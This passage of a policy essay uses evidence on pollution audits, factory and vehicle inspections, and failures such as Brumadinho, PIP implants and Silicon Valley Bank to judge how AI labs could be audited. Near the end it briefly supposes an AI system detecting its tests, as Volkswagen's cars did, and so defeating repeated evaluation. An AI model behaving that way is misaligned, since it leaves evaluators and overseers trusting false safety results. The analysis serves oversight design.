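But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

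### Sending a second inspector

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit by a private firm, and randomly chose about half of them for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
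- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

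The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, and the results didn't affect their pay or the regulator's decisions.

Auditors chosen by the plants greatly underreported pollution. They reported only 7% of readings for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Such readings keep a plant legal and probably attract less attention than very low ones.

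| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false passes, although the 39% suggests that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

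The improvement came from the same firms reporting differently, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants that hadn't chosen them.

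The study's design may exaggerate the auditors' dishonesty, because auditors arranged their visits in advance while the engineers came unannounced. A plant could switch on its filters for the auditor's visit, so an honest auditor could record a lower reading than the engineers did. This might account for part of the gap, but it would hardly put nearly three-quarters of the particulate readings in such a narrow band. It also wouldn't explain how auditors could charge less than the measurements cost.

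### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants with assigned auditors. The researchers used standard deviations, which measure how widely readings vary, to combine pollutants that have different units. For example, one standard measure of organic pollution in waste water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre at plants that did not send their water elsewhere for further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

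Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Both results can be true. The average reading on that measure was 191, so a plant could cut its pollution a lot and still break the law.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because managers of slightly dirty plants had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

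The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. Air pollution hardly changed, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought those readings were genuine because the plants had histories of violations. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been the most likely not to file.

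The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was about $7,300, but they called these figures far from definitive. They also followed the reform for only two years, and the engineers and auditors might have started to collude if it had run longer.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the reformed plants got them together. The researchers would have needed some plants with only an assigned auditor, others with only repeat measurements, and so on. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups, with about 30 plants in each.

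Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts probably worked only in combination. If auditors had only received a higher fee, they could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. With repeat measurements alone, plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor. If auditors had only been assigned at random, they would still have had a reason to skip measurements when the job paid less than the measurements cost.

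Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had its own effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell in the first year of the other changes, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the new pay began a year later, with no similar rise at the other plants. But nobody randomised the timing, so something else may have changed that season. The comparison also shows only that auditors reported higher numbers, because the engineers had not yet visited the plants outside the reform.

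There is more tentative evidence that the repeat measurements themselves improved reporting. When the engineers finally visited plants that chose their own auditors, audit firms that had just had a reading checked began to report more accurately at such plants, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check their work there too.

### Factory auditors who come back

Inspectors can be lenient for reasons other than money. Clothing and electronics brands often send private auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct on child labour, working hours, fire exits and similar matters. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories,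 such as industry or location, can't explain the results.

The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. The researchers suggest that returning auditors may become friendly with managers, or may recheck known problems and miss new ones.

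By contrast, teams recorded more violations if their longest-serving member had more years at the auditing company, although each extra year added less than the last. Teams with training in auditing also recorded more, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. Teams of women recorded about 5% more violations than teams of men, and mixed teams 7% more. One possible reason is that the workers in these factories are mostly women, who may talk more openly to other women.

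An auditing company could therefore keep its experienced staff and still send them to different factories. Managers at several such companies said they mostly assigned auditors by language, availability and required training. A few saw an advantage in sending the same auditor back, because someone who knew the factory could finish sooner.

Unlike in Gujarat, nobody rechecked the violations. Short and colleagues treat a longer list of violations as a sign of a better audit, but a team might also record more because it is fussy about trivial faults. The choice of who paid also wasn't random. Brands usually decided, and according to the researchers' interviews they didn't base the decision on a factory's record, but some other difference could still explain the 8%.

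If the figures are right, the effects are modest. A returning auditor recorded about one fewer violation for every three audits. This gives some support to the worry that evaluators who work in a lab's offices will become too friendly to criticise it. But factory auditors only visit, so the study can't show what happens to someone who works beside the same engineers for eleven weeks.

### When inspectors compete for customers

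In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price but could attract customers by passing their cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back for the next year's test. Passing a car might also keep the owner's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

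*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million car inspections at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. For each additional garage within a fifth of a mile, the share of cars that passed rose by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this meant that an extra competitor led to roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passing instead (0.07 ÷ 7). The result held after the researchers allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

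Garages with nearby competitors might be more lenient for some other reason, so the researchers looked at cases where competition shouldn't matter. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and competition had little effect on their test results either. New garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones, which makes sense given that about three-quarters of them stopped testing within two years.

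The most useful comparison for AI is between older cars and newer ones, which were harder to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test, but this also resets several indicators, which then show that the car isn't ready for testing until it has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two unready indicators in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so the trick worked more easily on the older ones. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Allowing one fewer unready indicator seems to have removed most of the leniency that competition caused.

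Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates and did not retest any cars, so they couldn't tell which garages cheated. Their findings still help interpret the Gujarat reform. New York had already fixed the fee, but garages competed by being lenient because drivers could choose where to go. A fixed fee probably does little while the inspected party can choose the inspector.

Competition can also tempt inspected companies to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes later research that compared carmakers' actual emissions with the strictness of the standards and the amount of competition. The researchers found more cheating where competition was fiercer, whether they measured competition by market share or by the number of similar models on sale.

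### Do government inspections reduce injuries?

Accurate reports are of little use if nothing changes afterwards. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection, which let researchers study the effects of inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms.

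Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others (95% confidence interval: 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the benefit lasted at least five years. Levine estimated that one inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over that time. The estimate depends heavily on a survey in which executives guessed how much injuries cost them indirectly, such as through lost production.

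The researchers found no sign that inspections led firms to cut jobs or go out of business. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but they couldn't rule out a fall of up to about 8% or a rise of up to about 9%.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because firms' own injury logs would have been misleading. Inspectors often tell firms to keep better records, so an inspected firm may log more injuries even as it becomes safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled after the government fined a few of them for poor records. An AI lab that starts looking harder for incidents may likewise report more of them without having become more dangerous.

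The study is weaker evidence than a clinical trial, although Levine compared it to one. The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had picked at random, but not which others had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. They matched these to the inspected firms by industry, region and size, and injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. Because the researchers chose the comparison firms, the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

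Other research has found similar results. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, combined studies from Europe and North America and found that the risk of injury was 25% lower at inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval: 3% to 43%). Results varied widely between studies, very few of which were randomised. One randomised trial measured sick leave and found no statistically significant effect. Earlier reviews that Schubert and colleagues summarise attribute much of the benefit to the threat of penalties and suggest that inspections work better when they focus on specific hazards.

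All this evidence concerns officials whom the inspected firms neither chose nor paid. Schubert and colleagues also wanted to study inspections by accident insurers, which are common in Germany, but the insurers withheld their reports on data protection grounds. The fall in injuries is poor evidence that an auditor hired by an AI lab will make the lab safer, because that auditor may lack both independence and the power to punish.

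### What carries over to AI labs?

An auditor that a lab hires under the Accord will probably want the contract renewed, just as auditors in Gujarat did. Refusing the lab's money solves only part of the problem, since an evaluator such as METR still depends on the lab for access. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries, but they believe every market for third-party audits has this basic conflict of interest.

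The Gujarat experiment's way of checking measurements applies much less well to AI labs. It could expose false reports because two competent people who measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar results. Emissions vary from day to day, but if the auditor is honest, the differences between their results should roughly cancel out over many readings. The table compares chimney measurements with the other things inspectors check.

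| What the inspector checks | Is there an agreed measure? | Can a second inspector repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Dust from a boiler | Yes, with a legal limit | Yes, at the same chimney |
| A car's emissions controls | Yes, in the car's computer | Yes, unless someone has erased the codes |
| Working conditions in a factory | Partly, through a list of violations | Partly, because the result depends on who is on the team |
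| Signatures before an AI model's release | Yes, if the lab's promise is precise | Yes, from the same records |
| The safety of an AI system | No | A second tester can rerun a test, but no test settles whether the system is safe |

Part of a lab audit is therefore quite like a pollution audit. If an auditor reports that an officer signed 59 risk assessments on time, someone else can check the same 59 files to see whether that is true.

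It is harder to tell whether an auditor was lenient about a model's safety. If a second team gets dangerous help from a model that a first team had cleared, the first team may have gone easy on the lab, or it may have missed the right prompt. In Gujarat, when an auditor wrote down 140 and the engineers found 400, an honest mistake was a much less likely explanation, especially if this kept happening.

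An auditor of AI systems also has more room to favour a client without lying. The auditors in Gujarat had to invent numbers, but someone testing a model could choose easy questions, stop early or call a worrying result inconclusive, and still write a report in which every sentence is true. In New York, competition produced leniency mainly where the test was easy to manipulate. This suggests that competition could make AI auditors lenient too, because they choose so much of the test themselves.

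Repeating a test may not help if the system can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could. A second laboratory would have got the same false result as the first. Measurements from cars in ordinary use were far more reliable, according to Kellogg Insight. Two honest teams of AI testers could likewise get the same wrong result if the AI system can detect their tests.

The number of companies also affects how much an auditor depends on each client. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. An audit team in Gujarat with 15 plants as clients would lose about 7% of its work if one left, while an auditor with two leading labs as clients could lose half of its work by offending one.

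It's less clear whether having only a few auditors would make audits better or worse. A well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal, and Duflo and colleagues accept that this can improve audits in a concentrated market, but they add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without supervision. More auditors could also mean more leniency if labs can choose among them. Bennett and colleagues cite research on credit rating agencies, which companies pay to rate their debts. It found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

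With so few labs, it would also be hard to tell whether a reform had worked. If a government randomly assigned independent auditors to three of the six companies in the Accord and the reform did nothing, those three would still all do better than the other three one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. Any weaker result would prove very little. Researchers could get a larger sample by randomly assigning auditors to individual releases, since a lab may make hundreds in a year, but they could then compare only the parts of an audit that auditors repeat for each release.

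## Where has inspection prevented disasters, and where has it missed them?

The researchers in Gujarat could measure dishonesty because they had hundreds of pollution readings to compare. Disasters are too rare for that, so most of the evidence about them comes from official inquiries and court cases. An inquiry can often establish what an inspector signed and should have known, but not how many similar inspectors did the job properly.

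### The Brumadinho dam

Dam I, owned by the mining company Vale, held back waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil. Brazilian law required a declaration from engineers that the dam was stable. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, one of the companies that grew out of Germany's boiler inspection associations, signed that declaration. On 25 January 2019 the dam collapsed in less than ten seconds. The mud killed 270 people, or 272 by the families' count, which includes two unborn children.

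The dam had been close to failure for some time. According to Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, the dam was steep, poorly drained and full of loose, wet, heavy waste. Iron oxide had bonded the particles together, so the waste stayed stiff until it suddenly lost its strength and flowed like a liquid. Slow movement inside the dam and heavy rain were enough to trigger this loss of strength.

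A drone video taken a week before the dam collapsed showed no sign of trouble, so an inspector walking along it would have noticed nothing. Radar and other instruments had not detected any significant movement. But engineers had already drilled into the dam and tested the waste inside, and the results indicated that it was loose, saturated and brittle.

The dispute is about what TÜV SÜD's engineers did with such results. Engineers express the stability of a slope as a factor of safety:

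factor of safety = strength resisting a slide ÷ load causing a slide

A slope with a safety factor of 1.0 is on the verge of failing. According to Brazilian prosecutors, TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 if the waste suddenly lost strength. Experts consulted by Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD accepted 1.05 as the minimum and signed. Investigators also found an email in which a TÜV SÜD engineer expected Vale to press the firm to sign even if the dam didn't pass. The prosecutors allege that Vale dropped another firm that would not sign, and that Vale was also paying TÜV SÜD for other work at the time.

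TÜV SÜD denies wrongdoing and says its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. If so, the auditor correctly applied a criterion that was too weak to protect the people living below the dam.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) accused Vale of manipulating safety audits since 2016 and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. Vale settled for about $56 million without admitting or denying the charges (Claims Journal, *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million*, 2023). The courts have been much slower to deal with the certifier, TÜV SÜD. A criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD staff began in Brazil in February 2026. Munich prosecutors have investigated a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 and still haven't decided whether to bring charges, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*,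 a statement by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supports the complainants.

More than 1,500 people are also suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for over €600 million. The court resumed hearings on 2 December 2026 and is examining whether the German parent company shares responsibility for the dam collapse in Brazil. The technical reports the court had ordered still hadn't arrived the week before, according to KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). It took almost eight years to reach a hearing on what one engineer knew. Courts can be this slow to act on liability, a threat that some people hope will keep AI auditors careful.

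The expert panel explained in detail why the dam fell, but not why anyone certified it. Vale's lawyers had hired the panel to find the technical causes, and The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* notes that the panel did not assess corporate or personal responsibility.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 or more women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV SÜD, had audited PIP's quality system since 1997, which allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on its implants. But PIP was filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

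TÜV Rheinland checked whether PIP had suitable procedures and records for making implants. It announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and prepared false paperwork before the auditors came. The auditors did not cut open an implant to test the gel. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland has always described itself as another victim of the deception.

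Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspecting PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company wasn't using an approved silicone. Accountants check one set of records against another in the same way. An inspector can compare a manufacturer's implant sales with its gel purchases, because a company that sells thousands of implants must have bought enough gel to fill them.

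Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the rules had required of TÜV Rheinland. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the EU court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. But if the certifier had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also found that the certifier's work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions under which they could claim damages to national law.

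This made it fairly easy for a certifier to stay within the law. It had to respond to warning signs but had no general duty to look for them, and it was unlikely to see many if it never opened an implant. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about poor manufacturing practice, which may have been one such sign, although the letter concerned implants filled with salt water.

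Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The European Union now requires certifiers of higher-risk devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of what the factory makes.

PIP's trick would also work on an auditor of an AI lab who can't confirm that the tested model is the one in service.

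### The Ali Enterprises factory

In August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions that covers health and safety as well as child labour, pay and working hours. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 of the factory's workers. Many people could not get out because the windows were barred and exits were locked.

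A local subcontractor had done the audit for RINA. Somebody could have unlocked a door for the auditors and locked it again afterwards, but the owners are unlikely to have fitted all the window bars in the three weeks between the certificate and the fire. Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructs events from physical evidence, simulated the fire in 2018 for lawyers supporting the families. It concluded that better exits and other ordinary fire precautions would have saved many lives.

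Official findings focused on how the fire started. A Pakistani tribunal first blamed an electrical fault, but in 2020 a court convicted two men of arson connected with an extortion demand. Arson doesn't explain why a certified factory had so few ways out. Survivors and relatives sued the German retailer KiK, which bought most of the factory's output, but a court in Dortmund dismissed the claim in 2019 because they had brought it too late. RINA denies responsibility, and neither court decided whether its audit had been adequate.

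The case is a warning about broad ethical certificates. An auditor who has to check many things, from proof of age to overtime records, may spend little time on the one item that could kill everybody in the building, and someone reading the certificate can't tell. The overall verdict of an AI lab ethics audit would have the same weakness if it covered data workers' pay, copyright and protection against biological misuse in one visit.

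### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two had crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

Boeing's own staff had done much of the certification work. American law has long allowed the FAA to delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf but are paid by the manufacturer. The agency does this because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything and the company's engineers know the aircraft best. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020), the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX. By November 2016 it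 had delegated 79 of 91.

Boeing also made MCAS much stronger during development. The early design let the software move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final design raised that limit to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change or understand what it meant. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked to judge whether the system had been adequately certified.

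A committee of the US House of Representatives published the fullest official account in September 2020. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. The committee also found a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

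Many people argue for relying on AI labs' own staff for the same reasons given for relying on Boeing's: they understand the technology, and governments can't afford to hire enough people who do. Those are reasonable grounds for using their knowledge, but Boeing's regulator came to depend on the company to tell it which changes were important enough to examine.

### Did the inspectors examine the product?

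PIP is the clearest case of a process audit failing. TÜV Rheinland examined the company's quality system, which did exist. Testing a few implants at random would probably have exposed the fraud, regardless of the company's paperwork.

The Karachi case is partly of this kind. SA8000 is mostly about how managers run a factory, but it also covers fire safety. The danger was in the building the auditors were supposed to be inspecting, and they needed to look more closely at its walls and doors.

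More testing would not necessarily have prevented the other two disasters. Engineers had detailed measurements of the Brumadinho dam, but the certifier accepted too small a margin of safety. Test pilots had flown the MAX many times, but engineers assumed that pilots would respond to a failure faster than the crews did. An AI evaluator can make either mistake, by setting a lenient threshold for dangerous capabilities or by assuming that users will behave sensibly.

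### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at a plant. The team reads the procedures and also watches people operate and repair the plant. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

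The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why utilities took INPO seriously even though it is the industry's own inspector and doesn't publish its grades. Another accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry, so every utility had a reason to worry about the worst plant. INPO also presented the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where the heads of badly run plants had to face their peers. The industry's insurer took the grades into account when it set premiums.

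INPO's criticism became much more powerful once a public regulator had shown that it would close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives left.

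American nuclear plants became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the utilities gained experience, so not all of the improvement is due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the government's resident inspectors had caught it in time.

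Like the utilities, AI labs could all face severe regulation after a catastrophe at one of them. But in INPO's early years most utilities had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by telling each other how they worked. When a US presidential commission on the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill considered INPO as a model in 2011, it noted that oil companies competed with each other and were more protective of their technology. AI labs would be even more reluctant than oil companies to let a rival's engineers watch their researchers for two weeks.

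### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited some of the factories inside to check working conditions for Western brands. They had not assessed whether the building was structurally safe, because their audits didn't cover that.

The brands and two international trade unions responded with the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies signed the agreement, which covered around 1,600 factories. Engineers who worked for the Accord, rather than for a factory or a brand, examined each building's structure, wiring and fire exits. The Accord published each report with the factory's name, a list of repairs and a deadline for each repair.

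The first round of inspections found hazards in every factory, more than 80,000 in total, and some buildings were so weak that the engineers asked for immediate evacuation. Many of these factories had passed ordinary audits. The inspections probably found more mostly because the engineers were asked to check things that social auditors don't, such as the load on a column.

The repairs were mandatory. A brand had to make sure that its suppliers could afford them and had to stop buying from any factory that refused. If a brand failed to meet these obligations, the unions could take it to arbitration. They took two brands to arbitration, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair its suppliers' factories. No AI lab has yet accepted anything like this. The companies in the White House Accord promised to hire an auditor, but no outsider can take them to arbitration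 over what the auditor finds.

Most factories missed their early deadlines, but by 2018 the factories had corrected about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. No collapse on the scale of Rana Plaza has happened since, though disasters of that size were already rare.

Even a well-run inspection protects people only from the hazards it checks for. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory that the Accord's engineers had inspected, and killed 13 people. The Accord didn't cover boilers at the time, but began to add them afterward.

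### Nuclear safeguards in Iraq and after

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Before 1991 its inspectors mainly verified what governments had declared. In Iraq they visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year, counted the declared nuclear fuel and correctly found that none was missing. But Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The world learned the size of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

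Inspections in Iraq failed because the inspectors could check only the material on Iraq's list. An auditor who samples releases from a lab's own register has the same problem.

The IAEA then expanded its inspections. It reaffirmed its right to ask for special inspections of undeclared places and began to collect dust samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, under which governments declare more of their nuclear activity and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. These agreements are voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought one into force.

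Stronger inspection powers produced some impressive results. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded anyway, searched the country for more than a year and reached the same conclusion. The inspectors had needed access to places Iraq hadn't declared before they could say with any confidence that the programme hadn't been revived.

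In North Korea, inspectors found signs of a violation but could not stop the country from building a nuclear bomb. Samples taken in 1992 showed that it had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA asked for a special inspection the following year, but North Korea refused, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

Arms control treaties vary widely in who carries out inspections. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In treaties with only two parties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. For example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with many parties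 used an international organisation's inspectors in 47% of cases, compared with 5% for two-party treaties.

International organisations also used continuous remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on continuous monitoring for an AI treaty, including data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when something looked odd. They want the data to trigger some visits automatically, because governments have tended not to demand an inspection when the suspect had a powerful ally.

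The comparison covers how treaties were designed, not how well they worked, so it is not evidence that remote monitoring catches more cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note weaknesses in the analogy. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 or several times that. An inspectorate would have trouble hiring people who could recognise a dangerous training run and even more trouble keeping them.

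### Bank examiners at Silicon Valley Bank

Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who spend much of the year on the premises of the largest American banks, reading confidential records and talking to managers. The supervisors can also order a bank to correct problems they find. They have more power than any evaluator now working inside an AI lab.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a test of how much such powers achieve. Depositors had withdrawn more than $40 billion in a day, and the managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next. The bank was smaller than the giant banks that have always had large resident teams, and the Federal Reserve gave it a new supervisory team only in 2021. But its supervisors already had legal access to its books, and they used that access.

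The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* summarises a review of its own role in supervising Silicon Valley Bank. From 2017 to 2021, supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory despite repeatedly noting weaknesses in how it handled risk. They rated its access to cash as strong. Examiners noticed in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that the bank was poorly protected against changes in interest rates, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for this risk when the bank collapsed four months later.

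The review gives several reasons for the delay. Supervisors kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus after they had enough to act. The bank had tripled in size from $71 billion to $211 billion in two years, and the new team was slow to think badly of it because it had earned a good rating as a smaller firm. Policy had also changed after Congress loosened the rules for all but the largest banks. Supervisors faced a heavier burden of proof and more pressure to avoid inconveniencing banks, and some became reluctant to press their concerns.

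An evaluator at an AI lab could easily fall into the same habits. A lab may grow much faster than the bank did, and a favourable report on last year's models could make a new team less suspicious of this year's. The science is also uncertain enough that an evaluator can always ask for one more test.

When the bank's internal tests gave bad results, it changed the assumptions so that the risk looked smaller. Its managers did not give the board adequate information. An auditor hired under the White House Accord should therefore be able to reach the directors without going through the managers.

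The Federal Reserve was judging itself in this review, which would normally be a reason for caution, but its account is unflattering. It later hired an outside investigator. Campbell (2026) reported in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the investigator's preliminary findings assessed three earlier government reviews instead of adding new evidence. Some observers also doubted that the inquiry would stay out of politics (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). There is little disagreement on the main point. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has said that supervisors knew of the bank's major weaknesses at least nine months before it failed and did not act appropriately (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*).

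Depositors knew none of this because American law keeps examiners' ratings of banks confidential. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing a bad rating could start a run on a bank that might otherwise recover. But the secrecy also meant that nobody outside could ask why the supervisors were waiting.

### What the stronger regimes had in common

| Case | Who chose the inspectors? | Who could force a correction? |
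|---|---|---|
| Brumadinho dam | The mine's owner | The regulator, if it learned of the problem |
| PIP implants | The manufacturer | The certifier, by withdrawing its certificate, or the regulator |
| Ali Enterprises | The factory | Buyers, if they chose to |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA oversight | The FAA |
| US nuclear plants | INPO | The regulator, with pressure from insurers and other utilities |
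| Bangladesh Accord | The Accord | Brands, which had to stop buying |
| IAEA safeguards | The IAEA, though states can object to individuals | The UN Security Council, if its members agree |
| Silicon Valley Bank | The government | The government |

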